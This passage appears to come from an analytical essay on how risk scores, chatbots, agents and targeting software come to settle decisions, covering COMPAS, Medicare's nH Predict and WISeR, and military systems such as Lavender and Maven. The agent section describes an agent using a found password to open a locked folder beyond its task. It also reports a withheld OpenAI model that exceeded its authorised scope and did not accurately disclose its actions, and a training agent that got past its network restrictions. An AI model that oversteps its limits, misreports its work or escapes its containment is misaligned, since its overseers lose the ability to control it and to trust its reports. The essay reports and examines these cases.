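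The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but it also required every presentence report that contains a score to carry warnings. Judges must read that the formula is a trade secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest bias against minority offenders, and that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. They must also read that the tool was built for the Department of Corrections, not for sentencing courts.

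Whether this restrains anyone depends heavily on how well judges know what influenced their own decisions. The court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Nobody else can verify that, and the judge in Zilly's case concluded that he would not have imposed the same sentence without the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may "consider" the score but may not "rely" on it. The dictionary definitions she used are clearly different, but a judge who has seen a ten on a bar chart may struggle to say which of the two he is doing. The department expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and Northpointe's guide for practitioners recommended encouraging them to override it where appropriate. Even under that sensible advice, staff accept the score by default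 and use their professional judgement only to make exceptions.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted the court to go further and require judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case, though she conceded that trial courts have many demands and few resources. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

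The Loomis ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, but equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, presented it as an endorsement in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". In 2016, ProPublica counted nine states where judges received some kind of risk assessment at sentencing. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) records that Michigan had begun to add COMPAS results to presentence investigations. Corrections agencies can also still use COMPAS for its original purpose, and equivant's 2024 advertising offers to generate a case-management strategy directly from the results.

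A legal expert whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed said that probation officers and other experts used to explain why a defendant was more or less likely to reoffend, and a defence lawyer could cross-examine an expert witness. Now, the interviewee said, "you get a score." One interview cannot establish how common this is. But if the description is right, the score has gone from being one input for experts to replacing them, without the protections that apply to expert testimony.

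### One chat window for every request

COMPAS left a record as it spread, in contracts, manuals, statutes and a court case. General-purpose models can take on a new role without any of these. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to shorten an email to her brother. Then she asks whether the email sounds angry, whether her brother has been treating her unfairly, and whether she should stop speaking to him. The chatbot replies in the same window, in the same tone and at the same speed each time. She can check the shortened email by reading it, but the chatbot's judgement of her brother rests entirely on her side of the story.

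The same can happen at work. A housing officer whose employer has approved "a writing assistant" pastes in two applications and asks which family sounds more in need. All five causes can affect her in one afternoon. She is still typing into the writing assistant, which is already open and has handled her letters well. She has thirty more applications to read, and the assistant's answer will be the first opinion she sees.

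Defenders of these tools can point out that a chatbot at least keeps transcripts, which no one has for advice from friends or colleagues. In principle, this makes the shift easier to study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied it using 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Two of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company had an interest in the results.

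To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read and sort the conversations. A smaller model screened out conversations with nothing relevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of human ratings, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

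One scale measured "value judgement distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements, and their understanding of values, to the AI, so the AI's values could override their own. Occasionally asking for the chatbot's opinion on a moral matter counts as mild, regularly treating it as the arbiter of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") as moderate, and systematically handing over moral judgement ("I only trust your ethical guidance") as severe. Two other scales covered the potential for false beliefs and the handing over of value-laden actions, such as sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

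Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

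The judgements were mostly about other people. Users asked "am I wrong" or "is this manipulation", the chatbot called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom pushed back. Sharma and colleagues consider a conversation free of the problem when the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. That standard is itself a debatable value judgement. A woman who describes being hit may be helped more by being told plainly that this is abuse than by hearing several perspectives. The researchers accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and they compare the chatbot to a doctor, whose position also creates a potential for harm that may never occur.

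The study offers only limited support for the idea that users drift from asking for help with emails to asking for moral verdicts. In most of the conversations with moderate or severe value judgement distortion potential, the level stayed stable rather than rising, which suggests that many users arrived wanting a verdict. But the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not see the slower change we would expect from scope creep, such as a person asking for help with spelling in March and for moral rulings by June.

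The researchers studied changes over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. That roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers do not claim to know its cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have fallen as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within those topics.

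Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, on all three scales. A company that trained a model only to please its users could therefore push it towards giving verdicts. The researchers used 360 invented prompts, designed to invite such behaviour, to test one of the models that Anthropic uses to score candidate answers during training. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not make the behaviour much more or less common. However, approval was well below average where the transcript contained signs that a user had actually acted or judged against their own values, often because the user had expressed regret.

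These figures mostly describe potential harm, not observed harm. In the main sample, the researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, and none for value judgements. They think these are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. That is plausible, but it also means the study cannot establish how many people made worse judgements than they would have alone.

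### Agents that widen their own task

With COMPAS and chatbots, people gave a system more to do or gave its output more weight. An agent can also overstep by itself, within a single job. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a broken payroll export by Friday. The file it needs is in another department's locked folder, and an old script contains the password. The instructions do not mention the folder, so the agent has to judge whether the lock is a fault to work around or a limit to respect. A careful employee would ask first, but an agent that has learned to finish tasks despite obstacles may use the password.

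In September 2026 OpenAI cited this general kind of behaviour as a reason for withholding a model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the company dropped plans for an October release after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

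The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in Digital Trends, reports Jain's view that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it keep working when it meets obstacles. Users want persistence, and an agent that asks permission at every step saves them little work. The press accounts, which draw heavily on the Wall Street Journal, describe the behaviour in general terms and give no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often it occurred or how serious it was.

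In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports the company's statement that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. This failure differs from the payroll example because the developers had meant to keep the agent offline.

Wisconsin's officials and judges widened the role of COMPAS scores over several years, and the software took no action of its own. An AI agent, by contrast, can itself exceed its task in minutes, while its users still believe they have delegated only what they wrote down. A register of approved uses might have caught the expansion of COMPAS, but the payroll agent would pass such a check because it was repairing the export, which was its approved use.

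Expansion by an institution and expansion by an agent can also reinforce each other. A company short of time may tire of approving every step and give its agent standing access to more folders. The agent then has more ways around the next obstacle, and some may involve other people's records. Deciding whether a working export by Friday justifies that intrusion requires a value-laden judgement, but the company may not learn that the decision was needed until the export is finished.

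## What happened when predictions began to settle who gets medical care?

A judge who reads a COMPAS risk score still has to announce the sentence in open court. But when a health insurer stops paying for a nursing home, the patient gets a letter giving the date coverage ends and may never learn how that date was set.

The best-documented cases come from Medicare, the American federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled. Traditional Medicare mostly pays the bills that doctors and hospitals send in. By 2024, 33 million people had instead joined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the plans (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). For some services, nearly all of them need the insurer's approval before it will pay, a requirement called prior authorization.

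### nH Predict and the Lokken case

Someone who leaves hospital after a stroke or a broken hip often needs a few weeks of post-acute care in a nursing facility or rehabilitation unit. The amount of care a patient will need is hard to predict. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate it. According to a Wisconsin Law Journal summary of a lawsuit over the tool (Brown, 2023), nH Predict compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function with those of six million past patients, then estimates the patient's medical needs and length of stay and gives a target discharge date.

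Such an estimate can help a family plan for the patient's return home, and it can prompt a case manager to ask why a patient is staying much longer than predicted. There is also a fair argument for having some benchmark, because a facility paid by the day has a financial incentive to keep patients longer.

A predicted length of stay is a poor limit on coverage. Suppose five similar patients needed 9, 12, 16, 20 and 28 days of care. The average is 17, which is a reasonable forecast for the next patient like them. But if an insurer had stopped paying at 17 days, two of the five would have lost 3 and 11 days of care. If those shortened stays then went into the database, the average would fall to 14.2 days. The tool would also look very accurate, because patients would be leaving on the dates it predicted.

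The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict as a limit. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, recounts the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists eight plaintiffs, who want to represent everyone in a similar position. According to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), they allege that the defendants "improperly delegate their health insurance claims review function to an AI tool".

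Kelly reports in *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* that internal company documents obtained by the news site STAT showed managers pressing naviHealth employees to keep nursing-facility stays to the algorithm's targets or face disciplinary action. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, which is less than five hours on a projected stay of 20 days. A target for the average stay would be looser than one for each patient, since short stays could offset long ones, but either would push staff to treat the estimate as a limit.

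UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations. This may be literally true if the software only produced an estimate and an employee signed every denial, even though the target left that employee little room to disagree. The documents support the claim that staff were under pressure, but they do not show that the pressure caused any particular plaintiff to lose care that the plan should have covered.

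In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that the surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its plan documents. Those documents included promises about how it would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs may be able to win by showing that UnitedHealth didn't decide coverage the way it promised, without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate.

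On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, what its developers hoped to gain from it, and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making". National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) says the court granted two of the plaintiffs' seven requests in full, granted three in part, and refused the two that covered the tool's financial benefits and the incentives for employees to use it. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, says the court granted six at least in part. If the National Law Review is right, the plaintiffs did not get the incentive records, which might have shown most directly how an estimate became a target.

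The case is still some way from trial. A scheduling order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August they opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a new defence, and on 4 September the company filed a *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). By then the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether the allegations are true.

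### The "90% error rate"

The complaint in the lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Press and social media posts often misreport this figure as the tool's error rate. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that the company relied on this.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and 18 of the appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has re-examined the other 9,980 denials. With that same reversal rate, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18, if the unappealed denials were all sound, to 9,998, if they were all wrong.

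The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. A family with a strong case and a helpful doctor has more reason to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate how many of the other denials were wrong. But a confused patient who lives alone may have an equally strong case and nobody to file an appeal.

Even the 0.2% is uncertain, because the passage that Kelly quotes gives it as a share of policyholders, and most policyholders have no denial to appeal. The share of denials that patients appeal could therefore be much higher, as it is in official data. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General, covers requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. KFF's figures cover prior authorization for every kind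 of service. The last two columns of the table apply each set of rates to 10,000 denials.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Reversed, per 10,000 denials | Never appealed, per 10,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint, if 0.2% is a share of denials | 0.2% | 90% | 18 | 9,980 |
| Nursing-facility admission, Medicare Advantage, June 2024 (Inspector General) | 18% | 95% | 1,710 | 8,200 |
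| All services, Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 928 | 8,850 |
| Selected services, traditional Medicare, 2022 (KFF) | 6.4% | 28.7% | 184 | 9,360 |

The official figures are in one way worse for the insurers than the complaint's. They show that insurers eventually reversed at least 17% of all their nursing-facility denials, including those that nobody appealed, which is a much higher minimum than the complaint's. naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, also in Becker's, gives UnitedHealth's own reversal rate as 99.7%, which is so high that its appeals process can hardly have been separating justified denials from unjustified ones.

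KFF points out that an insurer could have been right to deny a request it later approved on appeal, because the original request may have lacked the required documents. But the Inspector General concluded that insurers had initially denied some people medically necessary care. Reversal rates vary widely by type of care. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports from a companion study that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

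None of these numbers measures the accuracy of nH Predict. The Inspector General counted refusals to admit patients, whereas the Lokken plaintiffs complain mainly about stays that ended too soon. To find an error rate, independent doctors would have to make their own estimates for a random sample of patients before seeing the tool's. The sample would need to include patients who never appealed and patients for whom the tool's estimates were too generous.

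### Denials in batches at Cigna

Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over PxDx, a system in which doctors formally made the decisions. The complaint, as HEALTH CARE un-covered describes it, alleges that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor would have no time to open a patient's file. Cigna is contesting the case. If the allegation is correct, the software had in effect settled the claims before the doctors saw them.

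### Medicare's own pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs Medicare, began a similar experiment in traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

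WISeR covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes, which are synthetic products for severe or chronic wounds. It excludes emergencies and treatments where a delay could put the patient at substantial risk.

CMS had good reasons to look at these services. Financial Express cites KFF's finding that they cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes. Average spending each time a patient received a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, an increase that harder-to-treat wounds are unlikely to explain. Unnecessary treatment can also injure people. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?* reports that Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on just 31 services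 that are more likely to harm than to help.

Prior authorization has saved Medicare money before, without AI as a selling point. According to KFF, an earlier trial covering repeated, scheduled ambulance journeys saved about $650 million over four years. CMS extended it nationwide after it met the requirements for maintaining access and quality. *Medicare prior authorizations off to a rocky start, providers say* (Early, 2026) reports that CMS predicts WISeR will save $3 billion.

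### Who decides, and who gets paid

Each state has one private contractor that reviews requests with the help of AI. A doctor can ask the contractor for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and submit a claim, which the contractor reviews before Medicare pays. Medicare's regular claims processors still formally approve or deny the claim, but they must follow the contractor's decision.

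Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have sent the plan to Congress first. HHS argued that its notice was only guidance and that WISeR does not change Medicare's coverage rules. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejected this argument, finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims from the regular processors to the contractors. Because the contractors use new technology and are paid in a new way, the change could affect whose care Medicare pays for even if the written criteria stay the same. GAO said the effects in practice were still unclear.

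The regular processors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. WISeR's contractors instead receive a share of the spending they avert, so they earn money when a request does not lead to a paid claim. To limit this incentive, CMS takes away a contractor's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its rate for poor quality scores. The MedCity News opinion article *Prior Authorization Has Become a Dirty Word in Healthcare* (2026) argues that this design rewards accuracy rather than denial.

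The checks on WISeR's contractors look weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records on WISeR and published about a thousand pages of them in September 2026. The records show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. Contractors also face a penalty for losing an appeal, but only if someone appeals. If WISeR's denials followed the same pattern as traditional Medicare's in 2022, fewer than 2% of them would be overturned on appeal. This figure may understate the check on contractors, since doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and a contractor saves nothing if it eventually approves the treatment.

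CMS also requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on every denial. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, by Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, explains that AI can approve a request but cannot refuse one. This difference is sensible because a wrong approval costs Medicare money, while a wrong denial can leave someone in pain. The rule protects patients only if the clinician actually reconsiders the case, and requiring a signature cannot guarantee that.

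### The first months of WISeR

The contractors were supposed to answer requests within three days, but EFF's records include one that went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey, doctors in Ohio complained of patients crying in pain while they waited and of having to cancel surgery.

CMS noticed many of the problems itself. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix had issued blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. In Ohio, Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, so CMS demanded a corrective-action plan and threatened to withhold payments. EFF reports that Virtix also had to submit such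 a plan.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a tight schedule and said its technical faults had not affected clinical review. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished, and it said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval was a fairly safe kind of failure for patients, but it defeated the purpose of the programme.

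According to EFF's post, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Financial Express attributes a figure of 5,944 to EFF, so the total is uncertain. Virtix refused more requests than it approved. By comparison, KFF found that CMS refused 22.9% of prior authorization requests in traditional Medicare in 2024. But those requests were for other services, and the refusal rate would also be high if CMS had chosen its targets well.

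Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first estimate of WISeR's effect on treatment in a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in October 2026. They compared the first six months of the pilot with the two years before it, using records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics (HealthDay, 2026). Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the six WISeR states with the change everywhere else. If injections fell by 20% in the pilot states and by 5% in the others, the method would attribute the 15-point difference to WISeR, assuming that injections would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

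Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other covered services fell by 19.5%. These are large effects for six months. Neprash said "the key question we can't yet answer" is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may have stopped offering useless injections, or patients may have given up on useful ones. Some patients may also have moved their treatment forward to December, before the rules took effect, which would exaggerate the early decline. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the study, and one author disclosed ties to a health insurer.

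### Paperwork, prior authorization and AI

Much of the harm that patients and doctors report from WISeR may have nothing to do with AI. A contractor that forgets to send decision letters would cause the same delays if it reviewed every request by hand. CMS can fix such failures with deadlines and penalties. It wrote to four contractors within three months, which suggests that it was monitoring their work.

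Prior authorization also makes some patients wait and discourages others from getting care, however well a contractor runs it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every few months. Early in 2026 he made the trip once and learned that he needed approval, then made it again for the injection. His clinic later asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he didn't go. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. The rushed launch presumably caused some of that delay.

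The harm from AI itself would be the denials and delays that the same reviewers would not have caused without it. WISeR's design makes this harm very hard to detect, because each pilot state got prior authorization, AI and the new payment scheme on the same day. The research letter measures their combined effect. CMS could learn more by giving some reviewers, chosen at random, the patient's file without the AI's assessment and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who see both. EFF asked for the contractors' tests of accuracy and bias, and it still considered the systems largely unknown after the September release.

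In the Lokken case, too, an insurer could have held staff to a printed table of average stays and cut off many of the same patients. nH Predict adds a specific date for each person, which looks like an individual assessment and gives managers something to enforce across thousands of cases. If the allegations are right, the harm came from combining the estimate with the target, and a more accurate estimate would have reduced that harm but not eliminated it.

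For now, WISeR's contractors have a fairly narrow job, checking requests against coverage rules that Medicare has published. But a June 2025 planning document, among the records that EFF obtained, lists services that CMS might add later. They include air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans, some of which would need urgent decisions. The list also includes medicines that have no public coverage criteria. For those, the contractor or its software would have to supply its own standard for who should get the drug.

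## What happened when data analysis tools entered decisions to use force?

Unlike an insurer's refusal to pay, which patients can appeal though few do, an air strike or an armed boarding can't be appealed, so someone has to find any mistake before the order is carried out. In the spring of 2026, American officials found a mistake when their aircraft were already in the air.

### The Chinese ship

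During the United States' war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report warned that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that the report was false and that its author had used AI to prepare it.

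Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources called it "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

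Asking a chatbot what an entry on a manifest probably refers to is using it as a reading aid, much like the hospital's one-page summary of a patient's notes. This chatbot went beyond summarising when it combined the manifest with other intelligence and drew an inference. Its answer was still only a lead, which the analyst could have checked against the sources. It became grounds for force when the analyst circulated it as a finished report. Military decision-makers are used to relying on reports in that format, so the second use of AI mattered even though it only changed the format. Colleagues who receive a standard report are likely to assume that someone has already asked where the information came from, whereas they would probably ring to ask about a rough note.

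Even with a correct identification, commanders deciding whether to board would have had to weigh the danger of letting the cargo through against the danger of a fight with China.

Much about the incident remains unknown. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), like the other accounts, relies on CNN's four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two may be small, since Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former official describing the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". We also don't know whether the chatbot's answer contained any warning of uncertainty, or what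 made officials look again. The safeguards worked, though late, if a routine check before every boarding exposed the error, but the United States was lucky if the discovery depended on one officer happening to be suspicious.

Analysts made mistakes like this before they had chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have never questioned where their data came from. AI, she said, makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for them to see where the data came from. The analyst may not have broken a rule, since no single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation, according to officials who spoke to CNN.

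### Lavender

The report on the ship was wrong about one cargo, but a system that scores a whole population can make the same mistake about thousands of people. Arab News reports that Israel has used several machine-learning systems in Gaza to propose targets and plan strikes, and that its analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

The most disputed of these systems is Lavender, which Yuval Abraham described in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. According to his sources, the software learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a messaging group with a known militant raised a person's score, as did frequent changes of phone or address, though many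 civilians lose their phones and homes in a war. The officers said these proxies sometimes matched police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or a man who had acquired a militant's old phone. One source said the developers had used the label "Hamas operative" loosely when they trained the system.

The officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a few hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. If 10% of those marks were wrong, about 3,700 of these people had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. These figures estimate how many people the system wrongly marked,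 not how many the army killed, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The 10% is also an average. Suppose half the people on a list each have a 98% chance of being militants and the other half have an 82% chance. The list is 90% correct overall, but nearly one in five people in the second half are mistakes. Abraham's sources said that commanders pressed for more targets and that lowering the cut-off score produced them, so the added names were probably the least reliable. The threshold formula used for the hospital patients implies that an army willing to strike someone with an 82% chance of being a militant treats mistakenly killing a civilian as about 4.6 times as bad as leaving a militant alive.

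Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. According to Keating, +972 reported that staff often served as a "rubber stamp".

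The system's mistakes also endangered people who were never on the list. According to Abraham's sources, the army often struck junior militants at home, where they were easiest to find, and in the first weeks of the war it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each militant. It accepted more than 100 for a senior commander on several occasions.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders judge case by case whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

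The military's account describes Lavender as decision support, whereas the officers' account suggests that they delegated decisions to it and gave only formal approval. The same software could fit either account. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would do much to settle the dispute, but the military has not published any.

### How Maven grew

Maven, the American military's best-known targeting system, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have software label objects in drone video, so that analysts would not have to watch every hour of it. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this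 the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes. Moore still described a limited role for the algorithms, which was to find "where there might be threats".

Maven did this first job less well than human analysts, according to Pentagon data made public in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. The software correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for the analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions may be much better, but the military was already using the software to help choose targets at the time of these figures.

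By 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from more than 150 sources. In the Iran war it ran Anthropic's language model Claude and, according to the defence policy publication War on the Rocks, helped to "generate and prioritize targets". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

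The military extended a system for recognising things into one that also helps to set priorities, like the hospital that sorted its deterioration flags into a queue. An analyst can check a label on a truck by looking at the video. To check a proposed target, she needs to know what the building is used for now, who uses it and how old each piece of intelligence is. Ranking a thousand targets also requires a view of what the war is meant to achieve, because a general who wants to stop missile launches would order the list differently from one who wants to weaken the government.

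### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 had died, but did not treat that as final. The Arms Control Association puts the number above 170.

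The evidence strongly suggests that an American strike hit a school that the military had mistaken for a base. The missiles appear to have been Tomahawks, and the United States is the only country in the conflict that uses them, as the munitions analyst N.R. Jenzen-Jones noted in a report carried by WYSU (2026). In March the New York Times reported that the military's own investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need.

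The school building had once been part of an Iranian military compound. At some point between 2013 and 2016, according to the legal journal Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

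Staff had other chances to find the error. Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a proposed target, is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone began it for Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. According to Bloomberg, no specialist in civilian harm looked at the site. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій* relays from the same investigation that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90% and that Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows the military did not take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

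Nobody has established what part AI played in this strike, and the United States has not officially disclosed whether it used AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets because military records still labelled it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final call.

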